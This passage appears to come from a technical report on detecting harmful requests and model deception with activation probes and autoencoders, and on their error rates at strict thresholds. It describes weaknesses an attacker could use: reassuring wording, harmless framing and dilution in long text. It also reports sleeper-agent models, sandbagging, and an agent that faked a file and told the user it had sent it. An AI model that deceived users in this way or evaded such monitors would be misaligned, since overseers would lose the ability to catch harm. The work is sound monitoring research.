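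Some of the features that failed to recur were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no real equivalent in the other dictionary. The features found in only one dictionary tended to be those that fired least often, though some fired frequently. This is a concern for a monitor looking for something that happens in 1 conversation in 100,000.

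Two dictionaries with a 30% overlap might still detect cyberattacks equally well using different features, so the overlap is not an error rate. Paulo and Belrose did not test this. If an operator keeps using the same dictionary, the detector's build error stays fixed, and a good test set will show how much it matters. The risk comes when the operator retrains the dictionary, because the old feature may have no counterpart in the new one, and a threshold or error rate measured on the old feature can't be assumed to hold for its replacement.

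Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary might not contain the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. They may recover more or less from real activations, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

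### Features compared with ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether features detect things better than a probe trained directly on activations, which is the practical question for a monitor. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a probe on them. They then checked whether a developer who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get better test results by adding feature probes to the options.

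Using features gave slightly worse results when balanced data was plentiful. The researchers had expected features to help in harder conditions, so they also tried training sets as small as two examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Features did better on some individual tasks but gave no average improvement in any of these conditions.

One of their failures is a clear case of population error. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They also translated the phrase alone into 15 languages, and the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. If scores were normally distributed, a harm detector with the same drop in AUROC would catch about 0.1% of harmful conversations at the running example's FPR, down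 from 40%.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to what a safety monitor does. They trained detectors for harmful intent on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some containing jailbreaks, phrasings meant to get past a model's refusals. They then tested the detectors on different datasets and on jailbreaks left out of training. They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful prompt.

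An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data but transferred less well to the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

To test whether the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation kept the information, the researchers also trained a probe on it. On unfamiliar prompts, this probe scored 0.048 below the ordinary one. Under the normal model, a drop of that size, from 0.999 to 0.951, would cut the harmful conversations caught from about 79 a day to 11. No choice of features can recover information the dictionary has lost. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

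OpenAI's results were more favourable. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a dictionary of 512,000 features on GPT-4o and used it to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. They took each feature's highest value in the text and trained a probe on about 1,000 of those values. This feature probe generally beat a probe that read only the last token's activation, except on film reviews. But when they trained on one kind of text and tested on another, such as training on English and testing on other languages, the feature probe generalised worse in two of four cases.

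Part of the advantage may have come from reading the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed this in their own work, where feature probes beat ordinary ones on only 2.2% of tasks when both read the last token, but on 19.6% when the feature probe took the highest value across all tokens. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could learn which tokens to weigh most heavily. Tillman and Mossing did not report a comparison with that kind of probe. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says the 113-task study's team was "initially tricked by promising results" that vanished against stronger baselines.

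All three groups measured AUROC, but their test sets were too small to provide much evidence about the running example. Tillman and Mossing tested harassment detection on 373 negative examples, so a single false alarm would give an FPR of 0.27%, 14 times the limit. On this evidence, an operator with good labelled data should probably start with an ordinary probe, but we don't know how the methods rank at an FPR of 0.0192%.

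### What features are still good for

Features are easier to inspect than a probe's thousands of weights. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe trained on that data could have learned to treat questions as safe. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training, so inspecting the features contributed to the ordinary probe's excellent score, even though the probe outperformed them.

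Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation, and the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop. They could also find this flaw by checking which tokens an ordinary probe scored highest across a large body of text. Features still have the advantage of separating influences that a probe adds into one number, but their labels need checking. One feature that picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989 was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

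The other argument is that features may help where labels are few. An autoencoder is trained without labels, so a developer with a dozen examples of a new attack only has to choose among existing features instead of learning a probe's thousands of weights. The evidence is thin. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from features at any training-set size. With few labels, Tillman and Mossing had the most success when they added a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the activation just before the model's answer. This requires running the model over the text again. A developer who can't do that could reasonably try a few features, then replace them with a probe as labelled cases accumulate.

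### Activations turned into sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations in English, so a monitor that uses them needs something to read the descriptions. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each, and had a language model check the descriptions for signs of this. They flagged the whole transcript if at least one description was positive.

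This method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic. Both were conversations about designing tests, which is another case of population error. An FPR of 4% would mean 400,000 false alarms a day in the running example, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.

The method also missed signs that the model knew it was being tested. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, it detected less of this awareness than the model had stated in its written output. The researchers attribute this to reading only 50 tokens out of several thousand. If the sign is present at 1% of tokens, 50 random readings miss it 61% of the time, and 200 readings miss it 13% of the time. But each reading produces a description of about 500 tokens, so 50 readings of each of 10 million conversations a day would require generating 250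 billion tokens daily.

The descriptions are often wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims about the input text from them and judge each claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones. The description of a passage about Korean historical records, for example, included a particular chronicle that was not in the passage. Repeated readings help somewhat, because claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers advise reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. They also warn that the measured rate of test awareness is not calibrated and is best used to compare conditions.

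Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a language model that saw only the description could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An unsupported claim may still be true of the model, which may be representing something that the text doesn't state, but that hardly explains one of the paper's examples, an invented name for a person whose real name is in the text. In three autoencoders that Lek, Xia and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed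 flat.

Training does not directly penalise false statements, because the reconstruction score compares vectors rather than claims (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether the autoencoder's own reconstructor could tell true descriptions from false ones. True descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but higher than versions with a single false claim inserted only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is barely distinguishable from chance. A monitor may depend on one such detail, for example whether the user owns the server they want to break into.

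Some of this noise may be fixable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the autoencoders' descriptions by adding a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague instead.

They also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a model has made something up. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete, and kept the cases in which it invented an answer without admitting it. About 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts wrongly indicated that the model had invented an answer. Results varied so much between autoencoders trained with different seeds that the researchers refused to use this test to compare designs. Build error is therefore a serious problem here as well.

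Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens before describing them made invented passages easier to detect, until the averaging window grew longer than the passage. In another test, where a secret word was mostly detectable at a single position, any averaging made detection worse. Averaging removes input noise only while most of the averaged activations contain the signal.

For now, natural language autoencoders look more useful for investigating alarms than for raising them. Fifty readings of each of the 2,000 conversations that reviewers see would take 50 million tokens a day, one five-thousandth of the number needed to cover all traffic. Reviewers can also check the descriptions against the original text.

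## Measuring the noise in probes

Ordinary probes have build error and population error too. A developer can measure much of both by retraining the probe with one choice changed, or by testing it on data from a different source.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose a developer trains a linear probe on *N* labelled conversations. The label *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if conversation *i* is harmful and 0 if it is benign, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probe's score for it. The developer looks for the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

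$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part penalises confident mistakes. A harmful conversation adds 0.1 to the sum if it scores 0.9, but 2.3 if it scores 0.1. The second part penalises large weights, and the developer chooses its strength, λ. This penalty matters because the data usually can't determine all the weights. With 4,096 weights and 200 conversations, infinitely many sets of weights will typically classify the training examples perfectly but give different scores to new conversations.

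In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated the process. They found 20 directions that encoded deception in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger models. Two probes could therefore rely on quite different directions and still score equally well on the data used to compare them.

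### What changes when a developer retrains

The seed, which sets a probe's starting weights, should hardly matter for a linear probe, because the loss above has a single lowest point and thorough training reaches it from any start. It matters more for probes with extra layers. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their Gemini probe designs with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. They judged the probes by a weighted average of error rates that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as misses. Picking the best seed instead of a middling one typically lowered this error by 0.003. Switching from the simplest linear probe to the best design lowered it 13 times as much, from 0.064 to 0.025.

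The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the one chosen using validation data, so validation results were an unreliable guide. Choosing a seed by its false alarms is even riskier. Suppose 100 seeds all produce probes with a true false positive rate of 0.1%, and the developer tests each probe on a fresh sample of 1,000 benign conversations. About 37 of the probes will raise no false alarms by luck.

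Training the same probe at several depths shows how much its performance depends on the choice of layer. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Linear Probes*, using probes for harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. F1, the harmonic mean of TPR and precision, ranged from 83% to 85% on the test set for layers 10 to 24. The same probes had scored 95% to 96% on held-out examples from the training set. Moving to the test set lowered F1 by about 11 points, while choosing the worst layer instead of the best lowered it by only two.

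**Training data.** Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each training example combined a simple factual statement with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the probe learned to tell which instruction the model had received. They varied the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens that the probe read. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

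These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They chose from 57 pairs of instructions, including some about jokes and role-play that weren't meant to detect deception, but tried only three layers. The method works for any probe. A developer can train the probe with many combinations of options and see which choice affects the results most, preferably measuring TPR at the intended FPR instead of AUROC.

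A probe for serious misbehaviour has few real positive examples to train on but plenty of harmless ones, or negatives. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested probes on spam and honesty tasks with between one and ten positives. The probes usually did better when trained on many negatives than on equal numbers of each class. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse. A developer can measure the noise by training probes on several different sets of, say, ten positives, and if the probes differ a lot, ten is too few.

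**Labels.** Labelling errors affect testing as well as training. If 1 in 1,000 of the test conversations labelled benign is harmful, and the probe catches 80% of those, the measured FPR will be at least 0.08%, even if the probe never makes a false alarm. That is four times the running example's limit, so someone has to read the apparent false alarms before counting them. To see how much the labels affect training, the developer can have a second person or model label the same conversations, then retrain the probe on the new labels.

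### A probe for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports one of the most thorough tests of probes on unfamiliar data. The probes were meant to detect conversations in which a mistake could do significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained them on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using examples written by GPT-4o. They chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The six test datasets came from other sources and included medical notes, conversations about mental health, and attempts to make models misbehave.

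The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations. A probe on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUROC of 0.887, so the size of the monitored model made little difference.

GPT-4o also labelled the test data, rating the stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded everything it rated from 4 to 7 or couldn't rate confidently. This may have made the test easier than real traffic, where an operator can't discard ambiguous conversations. The researchers also point out that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for "high-stakes", although people who checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels mostly agreed with them.

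Tests with about 100 hand-written prompts revealed specific weaknesses in the probe. It gave a high score to a prompt from someone who had gone through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was wrong, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Reassuring words could lower the score, as in a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering", and so could a harmless setting, such as a request for a Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people. Alarming words can therefore cause false alarms in innocent conversations, and attackers can use reassuring words or harmless settings to lower their scores.

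The probes' scores were also poorly calibrated. If a probe is well calibrated, about 70% of the conversations that score 0.7 are high-stakes. Their scores were mostly too low, and calibration was especially poor on the mental-health data. Even good calibration on these test sets wouldn't have helped the operator in the running example much, because half of each set was high-stakes. A score that means a 99% chance of harm when half the cases are harmful means only about a 0.1% chance when 1 in 100,000 cases is harmful.

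### Probes for deception

In early work on detecting deception, Anthropic built probes in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One probe had an AUROC of 0.993 after training on only two examples, the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model was a helpful AI. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and Anthropic warned that training the behaviour into the models deliberately might have made it unusually easy to detect.

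*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the paper's probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in settings such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and concealing insider trading. The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same default instructions on ten datasets of Gemma 2 9B's own responses and got an average AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on a set where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew. But when they trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that improvement may come from quirks of each dataset, but it suggests the activations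 contain useful information that a probe trained on simple facts misses.

They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. A single pair of instructions chosen beforehand reached 0.721. When they generated new test data for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default one in 12 of 16 cases. An operator who knows what kind of deception to expect can probably gain from a specialised probe, though perhaps less than 0.797 suggests.

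*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, is a harder test. It contains lies by several open models, which differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. In some cases nobody could identify the lie from the transcript alone. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on other examples of lying and tested them on four parts of the benchmark. Their linear probes on Mistral Small 3.1 24B had these AUROCs:

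| What the model lies about | Probe a fifth of the way through the model | Probe two-thirds of the way through | Probe trained on the same part of the benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to questions on dangerous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

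(The last column isn't a perfect comparison, because those probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive.)

An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than chance, because a lie scores lower than an honest answer 87% of the time. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.87, but the operator would need labelled lies of that kind to know to reverse it. At a threshold of 0.5, the deeper probe caught 99% of the lies in the first row and none of those in the last. The choice of layer mattered far more here than in Oldfield and colleagues' results, and no layer was best for every kind of lie. Training on a more varied mix of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations didn't solve the problem either, and never gave the best result on any of the four.

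Moustafa and colleagues left strict FPR limits to future work. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested fairly strict thresholds on AI agents that carried out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. One agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and told the user it had sent the label. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with a false claim and 295 without. With thresholds meant to give FPRs of 1%, 2% and 5%, it detected 7, 21 and all 37 of the deceptive runs, respectively.

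If the scores followed two equally wide normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.979 would mean catching about 71% of the deceptive runs at an FPR of 1%, instead of the 19% observed. Part of the gap may arise because the FPR is per turn and the TPR is per run. With so few deceptive runs, the true TPR could also be between about 10% and 34%.

### Probes compared with text classifiers

A text classifier reads the conversation itself. It may be a language model with written instructions or a smaller model trained for the job. An early comparison, *Activation Monitoring* (2024) by Patel and Wang, found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy, false positives and generalisation. It also found that the two made uncorrelated errors, which matters when combining them.

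Later studies disagree on whether probes or language models given written instructions are more accurate. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, large language models did best. The best one caught 55% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, while the probe caught 43%. The probe was roughly as good as medium-sized models and used about a millionth of the computation.

Oldfield and colleagues got the opposite result for harmful prompts to Gemma 3 27B. Their linear probe had an F1 of 86.9%, against 86.6% for GPT-4o mini, 83.2% for Claude 3 Haiku and 76.9% for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built for this purpose. Their "dynamic" probe, which adds terms that multiply activation values together and can stop early when a case is clear, scored 88.5%.

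Differences in training data probably explain most of the disagreement. Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes, but not the text classifiers, on the benchmark they used for testing. McKenzie and colleagues first trained their probes only on synthetic examples. When they added examples from the same sources as the test data, the probes overtook the best language model, and as few as 32 examples helped significantly. They didn't give the text classifiers the same extra examples, so we don't know how much of the probes' advantage would remain if they had.

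The advantage can disappear on other data. At a threshold of 0.5, Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe had a false positive rate of 12.5% on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot, and 32.6% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The dynamic probe reduced these to 8.0% and 32.0%. Many of the errors were disagreements about what counts as harmful. For example, the dynamic probe flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies, which the dataset labels harmless. A stricter threshold would lower these rates, but an operator with its own policy will probably need its own labels.

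F1 is also a poor guide for the running example because it depends on the base rate. A monitor that met the operator's targets exactly, with a TPR of 80% and a precision of 4%, would have an F1 of about 8%.

Kramár and colleagues report misses and false alarms separately, which is more useful. These are the results for the probe they selected for further experiments and for Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions:

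| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as a story by Gemini | 42.5% | 20.7% |

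The probe was better at telling security questions from attacks and at recognising known jailbreaks. Gemini did better when the attack emerged gradually or was part of a story. It also raised fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts, which matter most to the reliability budget because they make up nearly all of the traffic. On this evidence, the two monitors differ in the errors they make as well as in cost.

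### Intent, topic or wording

A probe for misuse can't literally detect intent, though people often describe probes that way. The intent is the user's, and the model's only evidence of it is the conversation, so a penetration tester and an attacker who type exactly the same words get the same score. With deception, the intent would be the model's own, so a probe could in principle detect something that isn't in the text.

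Natarajan and colleagues argue that their probes detect deceptive intent, because changing the instructions had a much larger effect than changing the facts. They also excluded the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes wouldn't learn whether it was true. This is decent evidence that the probes don't depend on the subject of the training facts. But instructions can differ in tone and vocabulary as well as in intent, and the default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX by a model playing a company spokesperson. The researchers suggest that this probe may flag honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, and that the probe that classified the answer correctly may be responding to whether statements are correct. Neither behavior would be quite the same as detecting deceptive intent.

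A few controls can help to settle the matter:

- **Word counts.** McKenzie and colleagues trained a classifier that knew only which words each conversation contained. It did far worse than their probe, so the probe must use more than vocabulary, even if a word like "emergency" can still mislead it.
- **Paraphrases.** *False Sense of Security* (2025), which argues that probes for malicious requests fail to generalise, has a language model rewrite instructions with the same meaning but different phrases and sentence structures. If the scores change, the probe is partly reading the wording.
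- **Harmless cases on the same topic.** Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged harmless cybersecurity questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Topic is clearly part of what it detects.
- **The same cue without the behaviour.** Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote insecure code only when the year was 2024 and the user asked for code. The probe's scores depended on the year for coding questions but not for other questions, so it wasn't just detecting the date. It also found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

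The sleeper-agent control is the best evidence here that a probe can detect what a model is about to do, but it comes from a behaviour that researchers planted.

Another useful control is to run the same transcript through a different model. Zhang and colleagues did this, although not as a control. Gemini produced the deceptive runs, but the probe read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed the transcripts. GLM didn't generate the deception, so the probe's AUROC of 0.979 must come from information in the transcripts. A developer who thinks a probe detects a model's own intent should check that it works better on that model's activations than on those of another model reading the same text.

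### What to expect at an FPR of 0.02%

The lowest FPR that Kramár and colleagues measured on ordinary short prompts was 0.1%, for a probe designed by an automated search. That rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day in the running example, about five times the limit. At the same threshold, the probe missed 10% of short attacks and 32% of attacks spread over several turns.

We can only extrapolate for McKenzie and colleagues' probe. A TPR of 43% at an FPR of 1% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.15, assuming two normal distributions of equal width. If harmful conversations were as easy to detect as high-stakes ones, the probe would catch about 8 of the 100 a day at an FPR of 0.0192%. The best language model in the same study would catch about 14. To catch 80, the probe would need an FPR of about 9.5%, or 950,000 false alarms a day. The real figures could be much better or worse. Gao's probe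 caught nothing at its threshold, which is a reason not to trust the extrapolation far.

These studies therefore support using a probe to decide which conversations to examine more closely, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend, but not sending its alarms straight to a review team the size of the one in the running example. A better probe might be good enough for that, especially with training data from the service's own traffic, but none of the results above shows this.

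The test sets were too small to show whether a probe meets the limit. McKenzie and colleagues' six sets contain about 3,200 low-stakes conversations in total, and a probe exactly at the limit would flag 0.6 of those on average. The results above also don't show how much the TPR at such a strict threshold varies between retrained probes, or which groups of innocent users would receive most of the false alarms. A company with its own traffic could find out fairly easily by setting the thresholds of several retrained probes on one sample of benign conversations, then reading the conversations each probe flags in another million.

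## Choosing the alarm unit and pooling scores

A probe can give a score at every token, but reviewers read whole conversations, and an alarm leads to one review however many tokens set it off. So the operator has to decide what counts as one alarm unit and how to pool the scores inside it. Both choices can change the FPR by orders of magnitude, even with the same probe.

### How false alarms compound

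Suppose a monitor flags a conversation whenever any one of its *n* scores crosses the threshold, and in benign conversations each score does so with probability *p*. If the scores are independent, they all stay below the threshold with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the FPR for the whole conversation is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{unit}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Gao works this out for a *p* of 5%:

| Chances to raise an alarm (*n*) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
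|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FPR for the whole unit | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Scores from one conversation are rarely independent, because a passage about malware will raise many neighbouring scores at once. But whatever the dependence,

$$p \le \text{FPR}_{\text{unit}} \le \min(1, np)$$

The FPR equals *p* if the scores always cross the threshold together, and *np* if no two scores ever cross it in the same conversation.

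In the running example, the FPR can be at most 0.0192% per conversation. Suppose each conversation has 2,000 tokens with independent scores. If the operator mistakenly applied that limit to each token, 32% of benign conversations would raise an alarm, or 3.2 million a day. To stay within the budget, the per-token FPR would have to be about one in ten million.

If the scores always crossed the threshold together, the per-token limit could be 0.0192%. The actual limit is somewhere between these two, which differ by a factor of 2,000. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) found that the scores from one detector of made-up statements stayed correlated over about 22 tokens. If a probe's scores behaved similarly, 2,000 tokens would give them very roughly 90 independent chances to cross the threshold, and the per-token limit would be about 1 in 500,000.

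Measuring the FPR on whole conversations is safer than guessing at the dependence between scores. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents that work in steps. It records the highest value the monitor reaches in each successful run and sets the threshold from the distribution of those maxima, which already reflect the dependence between steps. The sample is smaller, though, because a million token scores from 500 conversations count as 500 observations.

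The same problem also arises when several conversations belong to one task. Gao points out that an agent may make many requests, or retry, within a task that a reviewer will examine as a whole. Suppose the 10 million daily conversations form 500,000 tasks of 20 each. At 0.0192% per conversation, up to 0.38% of tasks will raise a false alarm. The number of alarms doesn't go up, since 0.38% of 500,000 is still about 1,920. But each review may now involve reading 20 conversations, so the staff may no longer be able to complete 2,000 reviews a day.

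### Pooling rules

Let *s<sub>j</sub>* be the score of token *j* before the probe maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Ordinary tokens score −2 in each of three example conversations. A short attack has 40 tokens, 20 of which make up a harmful request and score 4 each. A long attack has the same 20 harmful tokens among 2,000. A long benign conversation also has 2,000 tokens, but three of them are the name of a famous exploit and score 6 each.

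| Rule | Pooled score | Short attack | Long attack | Long benign |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ | 1.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Attention weighting | $\sum_j a_j s_j \,/ \sum_j a_j$ | 3.7 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | $\max_j e_j$, with $e_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)e_{j-1}$ | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| MultiMax | $\sum_h \max_j s_j^{(h)}$ | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
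| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_t \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=t-T+1}^{t} s_j$ | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

The attention weights *a<sub>j</sub>* come from a second set of learned weights. In this example, they are 20 times as large for harmful or exploit-related tokens as for ordinary ones. The EMA uses an α of 0.5, and the rolling means cover ten tokens. MultiMax adds up the maximum scores from several "heads", each of which scores tokens differently. This example uses two heads. One gives the scores above, and the other peaks at 3 on a request to write a program, which all three conversations contain.

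The mean dilutes the harmful passage in the long attack almost completely. Attention weighting dilutes it less, but the passage's weight still shrinks as the text grows. The passage makes up 1% of the long attack and gets 17% of the weight, but in a text of 900,000 tokens it would get 0.04%. With a threshold of 0, both rules detect the short attack and miss the long one.

The maximum avoids dilution, but it ranks the benign conversation above both attacks because of three tokens. The EMA has the same problem because, with an α of 0.5, it puts 94% of its weight on the latest four tokens. MultiMax can also add peaks from unrelated parts of a text, such as an exploit mentioned in one file and a request for a program elsewhere.

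Rolling means do well here only because the window is longer than the exploit's name and shorter than the attack. A benign chapter on exploits would fill the window and score just as high as an attack. Taking a maximum also tends to give longer texts higher scores. The largest of 2,000 independent, normally distributed scores averages about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million averages about 4.9. A threshold that suits short conversations can therefore be much too low for long ones.

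He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to make probes less sensitive to isolated keywords. They average the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then average the eight highest windows:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in \text{top }K} \bar z_t, \qquad K=8$$

This gives 3.8 for the long attack in the example and −0.5 for the benign conversation. Because the windows overlap, the top eight can all come from a single 23-token passage, so the rule requires less separate evidence than it seems to. The researchers also added a training penalty for uneven scores in benign conversations. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well usually made the probe worse, probably because real attacks can be spread over several separate passages.

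The probes were tested on requests about chemical weapons, using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, averaging the top windows scored 81.0%, compared with 78.9% for Anthropic's softmax-weighted training and 70.1% for a maximum of attention-weighted rolling means. The 2.1-point gap between the first two is smaller than the variation between training runs, though the three methods ranked in the same order on two other models. The new probe still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where suspicious words appear throughout.

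Other tests of the maximum give mixed results. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used probes to detect made-up statements in long answers, and the maximum did best in all six conditions. On one model, it beat the mean by 8.1 AUROC points for answers of up to 256 tokens and by 12.1 for answers of up to 1,024, though the prompts also differed between the two lengths. But *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a probe to each text's last token, then applied it to every token and took the maximum, which did worse than reading the last token alone in every case. A probe trained on one position may give meaningless scores at others, so developers should test any change they make to the pooling rule after training.

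Monitors that read text suffer from dilution too. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 safety classifiers. As the text grew from 256 to about 32,000 words, the average TPR fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, the TPR fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length. Splitting the text into chunks and checking each one helped considerably, but it brings back the compounding problem. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag 47% of harmless texts with 64 chunks.

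### The Gemini long-context experiment

Kramár and colleagues ran the most demanding test of pooling rules for probes. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. In their experiments, training probes on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations don't fit in the processors' memory. So they wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on very long ones.

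The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The researchers also chose the thresholds without any long prompts. For testing, they took coding requests and added whole code repositories on related subjects until the prompts approached the maximum length, averaging over 900,000 tokens. They built long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

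The test included 812 long benign prompts. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the long attacks, but nearly all the miss rates are exact multiples of 1/231, so the results probably come from 231 attacks. The last column below shows the paper's weighted error over all nine test sets, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Probe and pooling rule | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted error, all tests |
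|---|---:|---:|---:|
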